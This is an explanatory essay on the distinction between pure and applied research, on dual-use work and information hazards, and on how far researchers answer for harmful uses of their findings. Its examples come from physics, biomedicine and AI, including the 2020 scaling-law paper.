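# Pure and applied research, and the ethics of publishing dual-use AI work

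## What pure, applied and dual-use research are

Pure research aims at understanding, with no particular use in view, as when a mathematician studies prime numbers because they are puzzling. Applied research is original research with a specific practical aim, such as developing a paint that dries faster. Scientists and their funders have used these terms since the nineteenth century to argue mostly about money and status, but also about who is responsible for what science makes possible.

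Dual-use research has results that can be used for both good and harm. It can be pure or applied. It is common in artificial intelligence (AI) because a technique that makes a system more capable, or a precise account of how a system fails, may be useful both to people who mean well and to people who mean harm.

### The official categories

The standard definitions come from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for statisticians who measure spending on research and development. The manual divides this activity into three types. Basic research, the official name for pure research, is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical objective.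 Experimental development uses and adds to knowledge from research and practical experience to make new products or processes or improve existing ones.

A chemist is doing basic research when she studies how a class of polymerisation reactions (which link small molecules into long chains) behaves under various conditions. If she then adjusts one of those reactions to make a plastic of a given strength, the work is applied research. Experimental development begins when engineers scale up the adjusted process from the laboratory and test ways of manufacturing the plastic. The manual has similar examples from computing. Studying the properties of general algorithms for handling large flows of data is basic research, while studying how spammers operate and make money is applied research if the aim is to reduce spam.

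The expected use of the results determines which category research falls into. Statisticians can also ask how far off any application is and how many fields it might affect. None of these criteria depends on how the results are later used. The OECD notes that people doing basic research may not know of potential applications at the time, so a project still counts as basic research even if its discovery is later used in a weapon.

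The three types do not follow a fixed order, since development can inform basic research and basic research can lead straight to a product. Some projects, such as the search for a new treatment during an epidemic, fit more than one type. The manual also divides basic research into two kinds. "Pure basic research" seeks no economic or social benefit. "Oriented basic research" is meant to build a broad stock of knowledge for solving present or future problems, as when physicists study energy saving without a particular device in mind. This second kind is close to what the political scientist Donald Stokes named use-inspired basic research, which seeks fundamental understanding but is also guided by a practical use.

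The manual also describes how publication differs between basic and applied research. Researchers usually publish basic results in journals or share them with interested colleagues, and seldom sell them. Owners of applied results may protect them with patents or secrecy. But the manual adds that national security occasionally restricts the publication of basic research too. The definitions were designed for measurement, as the OECD cautions, and not to settle questions of blame.

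### Where the distinction came from

Scholars were already dividing their subjects into pure and less pure parts in the early seventeenth century. The Flemish mathematician Adriaan van Roomen separated pure from "mixed" mathematics in 1602, and the English philosopher Francis Bacon drew a similar line in 1605 (Kaldewey and Schauz, *Transforming Pure Science into Basic Research*). Bacon also justified the new science to the public by promising cures for diseases, new materials and new means of transport, and the Royal Society and other early scientific societies adopted his blueprint for organising research (Kourany, 2024, *The two ideals shaping the content of modern science*). Yet he feared that an appetite for quick results would spoil the inquiry by leading investigators to settle for "experiments of fruit" when they needed "experiments of light".

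The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge coined the English term "applied sciences" early in the nineteenth century, on a German model, according to Bud's *Applied Science Conceived* (2024). He used it for any knowledge that rests on experience, which includes nearly everything people now call science. Douglas, in *Pure Science and the Problem of Progress*, dates the present meaning, knowledge directed at practical use, to the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London.

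From the 1870s, the terms were used in a dispute over funding. Applied science could be funded by its own earnings or by industry, and university scientists worried about who would pay for the rest. The biologist T. H. Huxley argued in 1880 that applied science was "nothing but the application of pure science to particular classes of problems", which implied that a country wanting the applications had to pay for the pure science first. Three years later, in a speech titled "A Plea for Pure Science", the American physicist Henry Rowland scolded professors for degrading their chairs with applied work. A contemporary pointed out that Rowland himself took out patents and consulted for industry. Professors who argued for pure science stood to gain laboratories, lighter teaching and freedom from demands for quick practical results. Engineers at first resisted the idea that their work was merely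 applied pure science, since many of their investigations owed little to established theory. In Douglas's account, they had accepted it by the early twentieth century because scientists now enjoyed great prestige, and engineers who presented themselves as appliers of science could share that prestige and rank above mere craftsmen. The physician John Shaw Billings had objected in 1886 that researchers who pursued knowledge for its own sake were pleasing themselves and had no reason to be proud of it.

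Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the United States government's wartime research office, turned the professors' argument into national policy. In November 1944, President Roosevelt asked him what the government could do for research in peacetime. Bush (1945) replied the following July, in *Science The Endless Frontier*, that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends", and that it nonetheless provides the "scientific capital" on which every practical application draws. He argued that some investigations will certainly produce useful results, but nobody can predict which. Industry will rarely fund such research because it works under commercial pressure and towards goals fixed in advance. Universities give scientists the freedom that discovery needs, but their traditional sources of income were failing to keep pace. Bush concluded that the government should supply the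 money and leave the choice of subjects and methods to the scientists and their institutions.

Under Bush's plan, universities would get public funds without public direction, industry would get new knowledge without paying for it, and the government could expect better health, more jobs and a stronger defence. Kourany reads the report as reconciling two ideals that Americans had long treated as rivals, science for its own sake and science for the public good, by making them successive stages of a single process. Congress created the National Science Foundation five years later, but France Córdova, a later director, observed in her foreword to the anniversary edition of the report that the foundation never became the funder of all federal basic research, as Bush had wanted. Kaldewey and Schauz trace the phrase "basic research" to a 1919 congressional hearing on agriculture, but Stokes notes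 in *Completing the Bush Model* that Bush's report popularized it.

### Dual use and information hazards

"Dual use" has a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, which export officials usually have in mind, a technology is dual-use if it has both civil and military applications. For example, a rocket that launches weather satellites can be modified to carry a warhead, so governments require licenses to export many rocket components.

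In the broad sense, dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, whoever pursues them. Knowledge of how a virus spreads between hosts can help public health agencies prepare for an outbreak, but it can also help someone start one. The two senses often cover the same research, but an army laboratory may develop a better wound dressing, which harms nobody, and fraudsters may use civilian software to write persuasive letters. The broad sense is the relevant one for the ethics of publication, because what readers may do with a result matters more than whether they are in the military.

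In its broad sense, "dual-use" covers almost everything, since even arithmetic can be used to embezzle. In practice, people reserve the term for work where the possible harm is serious and the path from the result to the harm is fairly short. How serious the harm must be and how short the path are matters of judgement, and they account for much of the disagreement about particular papers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a related term, "information hazard", for a risk that arises from spreading true information. The term covers a working recipe for a poison but not a false rumour, which does damage by misleading people. Information hazards need not come from research (the address of a witness in hiding is one) or involve malice, since a careless reader can cause an accident with accurate instructions. The information also doesn't have to be detailed. After August 1945 every government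 knew that an atomic bomb would work, and that knowledge could help a weapons programme even without a blueprint, because it removed the fear of spending years on something impossible.

"Dual-use" describes research by the range of purposes its results can serve, while "information hazard" concerns the spread of those results, and so the choices about what to release and to whom. A laboratory may do dual-use work and create very little information hazard if the dangerous part stays in-house.

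### Capability research and safety research

AI researchers distinguish capability research from safety research, a division that resembles the one between pure and applied work. Capability research lets AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. One example is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 after finding that it translated between languages better than earlier designs and took less time to train. Most of today's large language models descend from it. Safety research is meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. For example, testers try to trick a chatbot into giving help that it ought to refuse, then report the successful tricks so that the developer can block them.

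Both capabilities research and safety research can be pure or applied. A theorist studying why larger networks learn better may have no use in mind and still help others build more capable systems sooner. Safety research ranges from abstract work on how networks represent concepts to routine testing before a product launch.

Capability research is defined by its effect on what systems can do, and safety research by its purpose, so one project can be both. When work done for safety also improves general capability, the improvement is called a capability externality. Researchers disagree about how much of the work labelled as safety research deserves the label. Even work that clearly deserves it can be dual-use. For example, the developer can use the testers' list of successful tricks to see what to repair, but until the repairs are finished, the list is equally useful to anyone who wants to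 misuse the chatbot.

### The norm of sharing results

Any proposal to keep such a list private conflicts with the old expectation that scientists publish what they find. The best-known statement of that expectation comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who described four norms of scientific conduct in 1942. As Kourany summarises them, communism, which many later writers call communalism, holds that discoveries belong to the community and that scientists should share them publicly. Universalism requires science to welcome everyone and treat their contributions equally. Disinterestedness requires scientists to work for the good of science and not for personal advantage. Organised scepticism requires them to expose every claim to their colleagues' critical scrutiny.

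The norm of sharing supports at least two of the other norms. Colleagues cannot scrutinise a result they have never seen, so an error in an unpublished paper, including a mistaken claim that a system is safe, may survive for years. Universalism also suffers if only a chosen few see the result. Secrecy therefore does harm beyond the loss of the information itself, and whoever proposes it should justify it. Bush likewise accepted that some wartime secrets had to be kept, but wanted most of them made public once there were grounds to believe that the enemy could not use them against the United States. He asked for a board of military and civilian scientists to select the material and encourage its publication.

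Merton's norms are only a default. Discussions of scientific conduct also recognise counter-norms, such as secrecy, and much industrial research has always relied on trade secrets. More important here, as Kourany points out, the norms cover how scientists behave and not the content of their work. They give no guidance on which subjects to study, or on what to do when an honest, well-checked and freely shared result would help someone commit a crime.

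The encyclopedia article *Pure and Applied* describes a widely held belief that pure science is more or less innocent and that ethical problems begin only when it is applied. Bush's case for basic research fits that belief poorly, since he counted "new and improved weapons" among the things that depend on such research. Researchers also face the practical question of how to publish dual-use AI results. Their tradition presumes openness, but a method or model is very hard to withdraw once released.

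## Where the line between pure and applied research can be drawn

The belief that pure science is innocent is of little use unless people can tell pure science from applied science. The OECD's definitions are based on the use researchers have in mind, which works well enough for budget statistics. People arguing about a single project also consider what the work contains, who is funding it and how soon anyone could use the results. Quantum cosmology is pure and research on quick-drying paint is applied by all these criteria, but the criteria conflict for the transistor, the first nuclear chain reaction and some well-known work in AI.

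### The researcher's motive

The criterion of motive applies the usual definitions to the researcher's own aims, so her work is pure if she herself has no use in mind for it. In *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction*, the philosopher Shaw (2022) quotes a famous version from the physicist J. J. Thomson, who described pure research as done "without any idea of application to industrial matters".

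Einstein is an easy case for the criterion of motive. His formula E = mc², which relates mass to energy, followed from the special theory of relativity. The philosopher John Forge (2008) writes in *Outcomes of Scientific Research* that Einstein thought the formula a peculiarity and did not expect anyone even to confirm it. During the Second World War, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, used it to estimate how powerful the bomb would be. It would be odd to reclassify relativity as weapons research because of that use, and the criterion doesn't require it.

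Louis Pasteur is much harder to classify as a pure or applied researcher, because he sought both practical results and scientific understanding. While solving the industrial problem of making alcohol from beet juice, he learned a great deal about microbes. Stokes regarded the result as both distinguished applied science and distinguished basic science, and thought the same of nearly all Pasteur's later career.

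Motives are also hard to see from outside, and it isn't obvious why they should matter to anyone but the researcher. William Anthony, the contemporary who pointed out Rowland's patents, asked why a scientist's motive should affect how others judge the contribution. Douglas recounts that Eugene Robin wrote in *Science* in 1944 that the distinction described only the scientist's attitude and no basic feature of the work. Shaw similarly argues that grant reviewers want to know what the research is, and that the applicant's own view of it as pure or applied doesn't help them.

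### Stokes's table

In his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes replaced the single line between pure and applied research with two separate questions, whether the research seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in view. The single line would put Pasteur in the middle, wrongly suggesting that he was only half committed to each.

| | No use in view | A use in view |
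|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | (no name) | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr wanted to know how atoms are built and had no product in mind, while Edison wanted inventions that worked. If research is rated separately on whether it seeks understanding and whether it seeks practical use, Pasteur rates highly on both, and his interest in brewing doesn't count against his interest in microbes.

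The table still depends on motives, and it turns matters of degree into yes or no. Douglas objects to the bottom row. She doubts that any applied research makes no attempt to widen understanding, since applying a theory to a new setting is rarely straightforward and sometimes changes the theory. If she is right, hardly anyone belongs in Edison's cell. Stokes could reply that learning how one filament burns is not *fundamental* understanding, but he would then have to explain what makes understanding fundamental. Shaw describes how little philosophers agree on this. The gravitational pull that someone's toe exerts on Jupiter is a fact about nature, but nobody thinks it worth knowing. Thomson thought that knowledge mattered when it extended the laws of nature, while the mathematician Henri Poincaré looked for experiments that allow the most predictions.

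Nor does the table specify whose use counts. A funder may have a product in view when the scientist has none.

### The content of the work

A second approach classifies research by its content rather than by people's aims. Research is pure if its theories and results are about nature in general, and applied if they are about particular devices or procedures. This distinction works at the extremes. Shaw contrasts the discovery of the Higgs boson, which taught physicists a good deal about the origin of mass but has little practical use, with the finding that a COVID-19 vaccine could be shipped at moderately cold temperatures. The vaccine finding was enormously important in practice but added nothing fundamental to virology.

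Forge argues that pure and applied research cannot, in general, be distinguished by their content. To make the hands of a grandfather clock move the right distance with each swing of the pendulum, its maker uses the relation between the pendulum's length and the time it takes to swing. Galileo had studied the same relation for its own sake. More generally, an artefact is a natural object that someone has arranged, and it works because it obeys the laws that pure scientists investigate. Pure and applied research therefore share the same theories, methods and results.

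Forge bases this argument on scientific realism, the view that theories literally describe the world and that their predictions come true because the descriptions are roughly accurate. Instrumentalists instead treat theories as tools for predicting observations, and a word like "radium" as shorthand for what the instruments register. Forge objects that an instrumentalist can predict that a Geiger counter will click near a sample of radium but can't explain why, and so can't explain why technology works either. The objection is reasonable, but the conclusion about pure and applied research doesn't seem to depend on it, since an instrumentalist could also say that Galileo and the clockmaker used the same tool.

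The transistor shows the problem with using content to sort research into pure and applied. William Shockley and his coworkers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, made a discovery that had an almost immediate application and was also important in the science of materials. The same results were valuable in both ways, so the physics can't be divided into a pure part and an applied part.

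Some results do seem to belong on only one side of the line. Suppose a physicist has published the solution to a problem for one set of values, and an engineer then needs the solution for another set to scale up an effect. A journal might well reject the engineer's calculation because it adds nothing to the literature. Forge replies that this depends only on which solution happened to be published first. If the engineer had done her calculation before the physicist published, the journal might have accepted her paper.

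He also considers whether pure science is distinctive in producing ideas that change how people see themselves, as Copernicus's and Darwin's did. But an applied project can produce a novel idea too. And people accept the conclusion that the earth goes round the sun as a finished product, much as they use a computer, and leave the theory behind both to specialists.

### The institution and its funding

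If pure and applied research have the same content, perhaps they differ in their setting. Research would then be pure when a university or research institute supports it for the sake of knowledge, and applied when a company, army or government agency pays for it to get a product.

Enrico Fermi's achievement of the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, is a good case for the institutional test. The reaction confirmed important theory in nuclear physics, marked the start of nuclear power and was the first step in manufacturing plutonium for weapons. Forge remarks that in another period the result would have appeared first in a scholarly journal. The work counts as applied research because the programme around it had a practical aim, so we can classify it without guessing what interested Fermi.

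But the test fails in both directions. Douglas points out that academic scientists also do applied work, especially since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 encouraged American universities to patent publicly funded discoveries, and that industrial scientists also do pure work. Officials classed some of Shockley's research for Bell as basic. In 2001 an American biotechnology company sequenced the rice genome, and Forge thinks its work on the ordinary plant was typical pure research. Policy-makers also speak of "strategic basic research", which is much like the OECD's "oriented basic research".

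Publishing habits are no better as a guide. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar reported in 1979, after Latour had spent time among biologists at the Salk Institute, that the scientists there saw producing papers as their main objective. This suggests that pure researchers publish while applied researchers keep their results in-house. Forge rejects this test because technical journals exist and companies sometimes give results away. The test would be particularly bad in an argument about whether to publish, since a laboratory could turn its pure research into applied research merely by withholding the results.

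Forge distinguishes pure from applied projects by their aims, and argues that the institution matters because it usually sets those aims. Aims are a better criterion than motive or location because a project's aim is often written down in a grant or contract. The criterion is harder to apply when several parties have different aims. Forge imagines a university scientist who accepts a company's grant and agrees to show the company his results before he publishes them. The scientist is aiming at a paper and the company is presumably aiming at a product, so the project has no single aim.

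### The distance to a use

The remaining criterion, distance, counts research as pure if any use is many years or many intermediate discoveries away, and as applied if a use is close. Relativity again counts as pure, and so does the discovery of the Higgs boson. Fermi's chain reaction counts as applied because a use was close, although that did not make its confirmation of nuclear theory any less fundamental.

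A deeper difficulty is that a project's distance from application changes over time. When Max Planck studied the radiation of hot bodies around 1900, the work mattered for the theory of light and led to quantum mechanics. By the late twentieth century it also supplied the foundations for crucial parameters in climate models. Movement from practical problems to theory is just as common. Technicians in the Second World War faced the practical problem of reading radar signals through noise, and about twenty years later reflection on their work produced detection theory, which became influential in psychology. Shaw calls this the "problem of change": a project labelled pure or applied today may have to be relabelled later, and no one can know in advance which projects will.

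In 1940 the chemist Michael Polanyi gave the example of atomic theory, which Planck, Einstein, Rutherford and Bohr built up between 1900 and 1912. He thought that its only direct product so far was a new lamp for lighting roads. No planner in 1900 could have asked Planck to help light streets for motor traffic that did not yet exist.

Distance from application could still separate pure from applied research if knowledge developed in a regular pattern. Vannevar Bush and others thought that understanding comes first and uses follow. Defenders of what Shaw calls the emergent model think that general insights mostly grow out of practical work. Shaw finds plenty of examples for each view and no good reason to generalise from either set.

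The uses of research can change over time, which is a serious problem for anyone, such as a funder, who wants a label to predict what knowledge will be good for. It is much less of a problem for a label that records the researcher's aim. Planck did not have climate models in mind in 1900, and the later use of his work in them does not change what he was trying to do.

Shaw keeps the distinction only for *urgent science*, because forecasts over a few years are more reliable than forecasts over decades. An engineer can say with some confidence whether a cost-effective battery for commercial aircraft is possible within five years, because the safety rules, materials and likely demand are known. Shaw sets three conditions for urgent science. The project must be feasible, with the staff, equipment and legal permission in place. Researchers must be able to predict that they will get the knowledge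 in time, which excludes a president's request for a bomb by next Saturday that harms only foreign spies. And the need must be morally pressing, as when the knowledge would relieve suffering.

Shaw applies the conditions to research on where people displaced by climate change should settle. The research may be urgent for the United States or Germany, but it probably isn't for Sri Lanka, which is more likely to lose people than to receive them, has few of the supercomputers that some migration models need, and faces food scarcity and coastal flooding at home. So a funder in Berlin could sensibly call the study applied, while a funder in Colombo could not classify it as either pure or applied. That may be acceptable for allocating money, but it is strange for a classification of research to depend on where the funder is.

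Shaw's argument also has a gap. Short-term research is easier to classify because people can predict its results, but they can do so just as well when a project isn't urgent as when it will save lives. The reasoning therefore seems to support keeping the distinction for all short-term research, whether or not it is urgent. Even then, the only evidence for a limit of about five years is what Shaw describes as a rough survey of scientists' predictions.

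### What patent records show

One advantage of distance to a use over the other criteria is that researchers can try to measure it. In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) looked for patents linked to 365,380 grants, nearly all of those that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2007. They counted a direct link if a patent acknowledged the grant, and an indirect link if a private company's patent cited an article that came out of the grant. About 8.4 percent of the grants had a direct link and 31 percent had an indirect one. Most of the commercial influence of this research therefore came through ordinary publication, and a count of the scientists' own patents would have missed it.

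Li and colleagues then compared basic with applied grants, using several definitions because there is no agreed one. Software matched each grant's summary to standard medical keywords to determine whether the project concerned a disease and whether it concerned humans. NIH records showed whether the agency had asked for the research or the scientist had proposed it. For grants that didn't concern a disease, they also looked at how complex an organism the scientists planned to study, on the theory that people use worms or bacteria when they want general principles and accept the cost of more complex animals when they want results that apply to patients.

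Whether a grant focused on a disease, on patients, or on simple or complex organisms made little difference to whether patents cited its work. Patents cited work from 35 percent of the disease-oriented grants and 30 percent of the others. The rates for patient-oriented and other research were nearly identical, and the rate for research on simple organisms was almost as high as for research on complex ones. When Li and colleagues looked only at patents on approved drugs, grants without a disease target took longer to be linked to a patent but ended up with a similar number of links.

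The result counts against the view that basic research is useless, and equally against Bush's view that it is the richer source of practical advances. But inventors cite articles partly to satisfy patent law, so a citation doesn't prove that they learned anything from the article. The study also missed research that reached a patent through a chain of other papers. More important, the NIH exists to improve health. Even its most basic grants fund biomedical research that somebody hoped would be useful one day, so the figures don't show how a field like cosmology would fare.

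In a study published the same year, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced longer chains of citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They measured distance as the smallest number of citations connecting an article to a patent. A paper cited by a patent is one step away, and an older paper cited by that paper is two steps away. Of the articles that had received any citations, 80 percent were linked to a later patent, and 61 percent of patents were linked back to an article. The typical distance was two to four steps.

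A short chain of citations between a patent and an article is weak evidence that the invention depended on the article. Still, judging by these numbers, research with no connection to any use seems rarer than the phrase "pure science" implies, and there is no natural place to draw a line on a scale of citation steps. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that papers cited directly by a patent had more influence than usual on other scientists. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that usefulness comes at the expense of understanding, and it fits Stokes's account of Pasteur rather well.

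### Whether to keep the distinction

Douglas concludes that the distinction between pure and applied research fails philosophical scrutiny. It can't be based on location, since universities and companies each do both kinds of research. It can't be based on content, since attempts at application have produced theoretical breakthroughs and theory has suggested new applications. And it can't be based merely on intention, because people are responsible for more than they intend. She thinks the distinction has survived because it helps scientists ask for money, status and freedom. Without it, she argues, we could measure scientific progress by the growing ability to predict and control events. We could also return to the outlook of William Whewell, who studied the tides in the nineteenth century both to advance physics and to save people from drowning when boats landed at the wrong time.

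Her case against drawing the line by location or content is strong. Her case against drawing it by intention shows that scientists can't escape responsibility by pointing to their pure intentions. That is a claim about what follows from the distinction, rather than whether the distinction exists. One can accept it and still think that wanting to understand the tides and wanting to save sailors are different aims, even in a man who had both.

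The philosopher Nils Roll-Hansen defends the distinction against critics of this kind. In a 2017 article that Shaw quotes, he complains that they take its supporters to believe that pure and applied research are isolated from each other, and then refute that belief by pointing out that science has never looked like that. He is right about some supporters, such as James Conant, the president of Harvard, who accepted the distinction in principle but thought that pure and applied science had been inseparable in practice since the nineteenth century. But others did hold the extreme view. Alexander Stern, who defended pure science in the journal *Science* in the 1940s, insisted that "science has nothing to do with usefulness", and the sociologist Edward Shils wrote in 1947 that applied work had yielded very little insight into the laws of nature.

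"Pure" and "applied" work better as descriptions of aims than as categories for whole projects, since one project may have several aims. Shaw gives the example of the poliovirus, which scientists isolated in 1908. Their work filled a gap in the evolutionary history of viruses and also made it possible for Jonas Salk to see, decades later, that a vaccine could be developed. Someone who values science for its practical results will say that the vaccine justified funding the work, while someone who values understanding will point to the evolutionary history. Because they can disagree in this way about a single discovery, the terms remain meaningful even though, as Shaw accepts, most research mixes the two.

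### An example from AI: the 2020 scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured the loss of language models, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of training text or the amount of computation, and some of these trends held across a more than ten-million-fold increase. Details such as the width and depth of the network mattered little within a wide range.

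The regularity is a power law. In its basic form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, the loss at a given amount of computation C is

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but does not cross, a is a constant and α measures how quickly extra computation pays off. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the part of the loss above the floor falls in a nearly straight line. The exponent is usually small. If α were 0.05, for instance, doubling the computation would remove only about 3.4 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss would take about a million times as much computation. The slope also varies from one experimental setting to another, so the equation is a local summary of experiments and not a universal theorem.

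The same curves can help a developer decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each piece of text, and concluded that it was best to train a very large model on relatively little text and stop well before it had finished improving. In their formula, the ideal model size grows as C^0.73 and the ideal amount of text as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, a developer following the formula would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much text.

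*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this rule with leading to very large models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020. In 2022, however, researchers at DeepMind concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, which meant developers had been making their models too large for the text they trained them on. Later researchers kept the idea of a power law but changed the recommendation.

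Motive doesn't clearly settle whether the 2020 paper was pure or applied research. Its abstract presents both the regularity and how to divide a computing budget, so the authors evidently cared about both when they wrote it, but they may not have set out to find both. Content doesn't settle the question either, because the same curves describe how networks learn and guide the purchase of computation. The institution suggests applied research, since nearly all the authors worked at OpenAI, which was building language models. However, Jared Kaplan, who led the project with Sam McCandlish, also listed an affiliation with Johns Hopkins University, and the group published its results openly, as university scientists do. Distance to a use is the clearest reason to call the research applied, because OpenAI introduced GPT-3 four months later.

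The paper is therefore mixed work, meaning research that counts as pure by one reasonable criterion and applied by another. It belongs with Pasteur in Stokes's table if the researchers were looking for a way to spend a computing budget while they studied the curves, and with Bohr if they noticed the budgeting rule only afterwards. The rule would have been equally useful to OpenAI in either case.

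## Does aiming only at understanding lessen responsibility for harm?

A finding put to harmful use does the same damage whatever its discoverer hoped to learn. Her aim may still affect how much she is to blame, and many scientists have believed that they bear no blame if they wanted only to understand.

### The argument that pure science is innocent

The belief can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

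1. Knowledge is morally neutral, or even good in itself.
2. Knowledge causes harm only if somebody later chooses to use it harmfully.
3. The researcher cannot foresee what other people will do with it.
4. Inquiry needs freedom, and scientists who had to answer for every later use would lose it.
5. Therefore responsibility for any harm lies with the people who apply the results.

The biologist Lewis Wolpert argued in a 1998 lecture, "Is science dangerous?", that reliable scientific knowledge has no moral value of its own and that ethical problems arise only when people apply it as technology. He still expected scientists to tell the public about the likely applications of their work. The philosopher Mario Bunge went further in *Towards a Technoethics*, calling all pure science "good or at worst indifferent" because it only improves our models of the world and knowledge is a good in itself.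 He argued that technology gives people power over things and one another, so some of it, such as the design of extermination camps, is evil.

The physicist Percy Bridgman cared most about freedom. In a passage quoted in the Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science*, he called "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter" unthinkable. He wanted to reserve the word "science" for pure science, and thought that society, rather than the discoverer, must decide how to use a discovery. He later wrote, in Physics Today's *Some of the broader implications of science*, that technology gives us more power over our surroundings and each other, and "it is up to us" whether we use it well.

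J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, defended the premise about foresight. In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) said that no scientist can hope to judge what his research will finally produce for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought such efforts had achieved little and would achieve little in the future. He said a scientist's true responsibility was to "the integrity and vigor of his science".

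The philosopher Thomas Douglas (not Heather Douglas, who wants to give up the distinction between pure and applied research) calls the resulting position *scientific isolationism* in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). Isolationists hold that people may make scientific decisions without morally appraising the likely uses of the knowledge. One of Douglas's examples is the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, who complained when *Time* put a story about cruise missiles in its science section. Guillemin said that the use and misuse of knowledge was "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists".

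Isolationism was convenient after the Second World War. *What is Basic Research?*, a history of the term, describes how American scientists who criticised a military technology risked accusations of subversion, while secrecy rules prevented them from giving their technical reasons. Separating science from its applications offered them some relief. Other physicists rejected that separation because of the bomb. *The past and future of RRI* quotes James Franck as saying that scientists could no longer disclaim direct responsibility for the use of their "disinterested discoveries". A convenient belief can still be true, so the premises need examining on their merits.

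### Neutral knowledge and other people's choices

Wolpert and Bunge disagree about whether knowledge is neutral or good in itself. If it is neutral, learning something has no value to weigh against the harm it may do. If it is good in itself, its value may still be smaller than the harm. Nobody can tell which is larger without asking how people are likely to use the knowledge, a question isolationists want to skip.

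Forge, in *Outcomes of Scientific Research*, argues that discovering the truth is not always good. He agrees that it is better to publish correct findings than false ones, which mislead colleagues and waste their time. But correct findings can also have terrible effects. Forge writes that a scientist whose results will support repressive policies must either hide a finding he thinks is true or help to persecute a minority.

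Forge also claims that nothing can be good apart from how it affects beings with interests, so a discovery has no value in itself. Many people would disagree, since it seems worth knowing how the universe began even if the knowledge helps no one. But his conclusion about responsibility needs only the weaker claim that the value of knowing something has limits.

Wolpert's claim that knowledge is neutral, even if true, does not settle whether scientists are responsible for harm. A true statement about a virus is neither kind nor cruel, but deciding to study the virus, paying for the work and publishing the result are actions, and people are responsible for their actions.

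The premise about other people's choices has more force. Someone who builds a weapon from a published paper makes his own decision, and it would be unfair to treat the paper's author as if she had made it for him. Thomas Douglas answers by comparison with arms manufacturers, who most people think should consider how a customer is likely to use a weapon before selling it. Most people think the same about firms that sell household chemicals that others could make into illegal drugs. A manufacturer may reply that he doesn't intend any misuse and isn't directly responsible for it. Douglas accepts that this may weaken the obligation somewhat, but few people think it removes the obligation.

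He draws only a presumption from the comparison, so a defender of pure science could still point to a relevant difference between knowledge and weapons. But the most obvious difference makes things worse for the scientist, because an arms dealer can refuse a particular buyer, while a scientist who publishes in a journal can't choose her readers.

Blaming one person more does not require blaming another less. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, Heather Douglas considers research that makes viruses more transmissible or more deadly. She writes that anyone who released such a virus on the public would be the most blameworthy, but the scientists who produced the knowledge might be blameworthy too, especially if the misuse had been easy to foresee.

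Scientists who deny blame for harmful uses of their work rarely refuse credit for beneficial ones. Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that no one had known radium would prove useful in hospitals when it was discovered, and that scientific work always had a chance of benefiting humanity. But doctors had to choose to use radium, just as generals had to choose to use the bomb. If Curie still deserves some credit despite the doctors' choices, the physicists can likewise deserve some blame. An isolationist could consistently refuse both credit and blame, but would then have to give up Vannevar Bush's case for public funding, which rests partly on the practical benefits of basic research.

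Bunge noticed the same inconsistency in scientists, engineers and managers who call themselves mere instruments when things go wrong but accept praise when they go right. Most of his essay counts against his remark about pure science. He calls the separation of moral, professional and social responsibilities "a cloak for wrongdoing", and includes scientists among those who cannot disclaim responsibility. He also proposes that a rational moral rule should have the form of a technological one. Under such a rule, anyone who chooses a means that leads to both a goal and a side effect has to value the two together. The rule therefore applies to a pure scientist whose paper advances understanding and also helps a criminal, exactly as it does to an engineer.

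### What researchers can foresee

In *I am Primarily Paid for Publishing…*, a study of how life scientists talk about their duties to society, a senior researcher said consequences are so hard to anticipate that "we have no reason to think about this". Younger participants were less sure. When one called science neutral and said only its application was political, another answered that scientists should be able to predict some uses of their discoveries and that you "cannot just wash your hands".

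Heather Douglas's view is close to the younger scientist's. She argues that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, and everyone is responsible for some effects that they don't intend. People are negligent if they fail to think about plausible harmful effects, and reckless if they recognise such effects and do nothing about them. For example, a researcher who releases software for imitating voices without asking who else might want it is negligent. If she realises that fraudsters will use it to impersonate people's relatives and releases it unchanged because the work is finished, she is reckless.

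Responding to a risk can't always mean abandoning the research, or nobody could study infectious disease. Someone who takes reasonable precautions and then goes ahead because the likely benefits far outweigh the remaining risk isn't reckless in the ordinary sense. Douglas asks scientists to consider whether the knowledge is worth the possible downsides and to adjust their choices accordingly. Her standard therefore requires weighing harms against benefits, and scientists who aim only at understanding may have had little practice at this.

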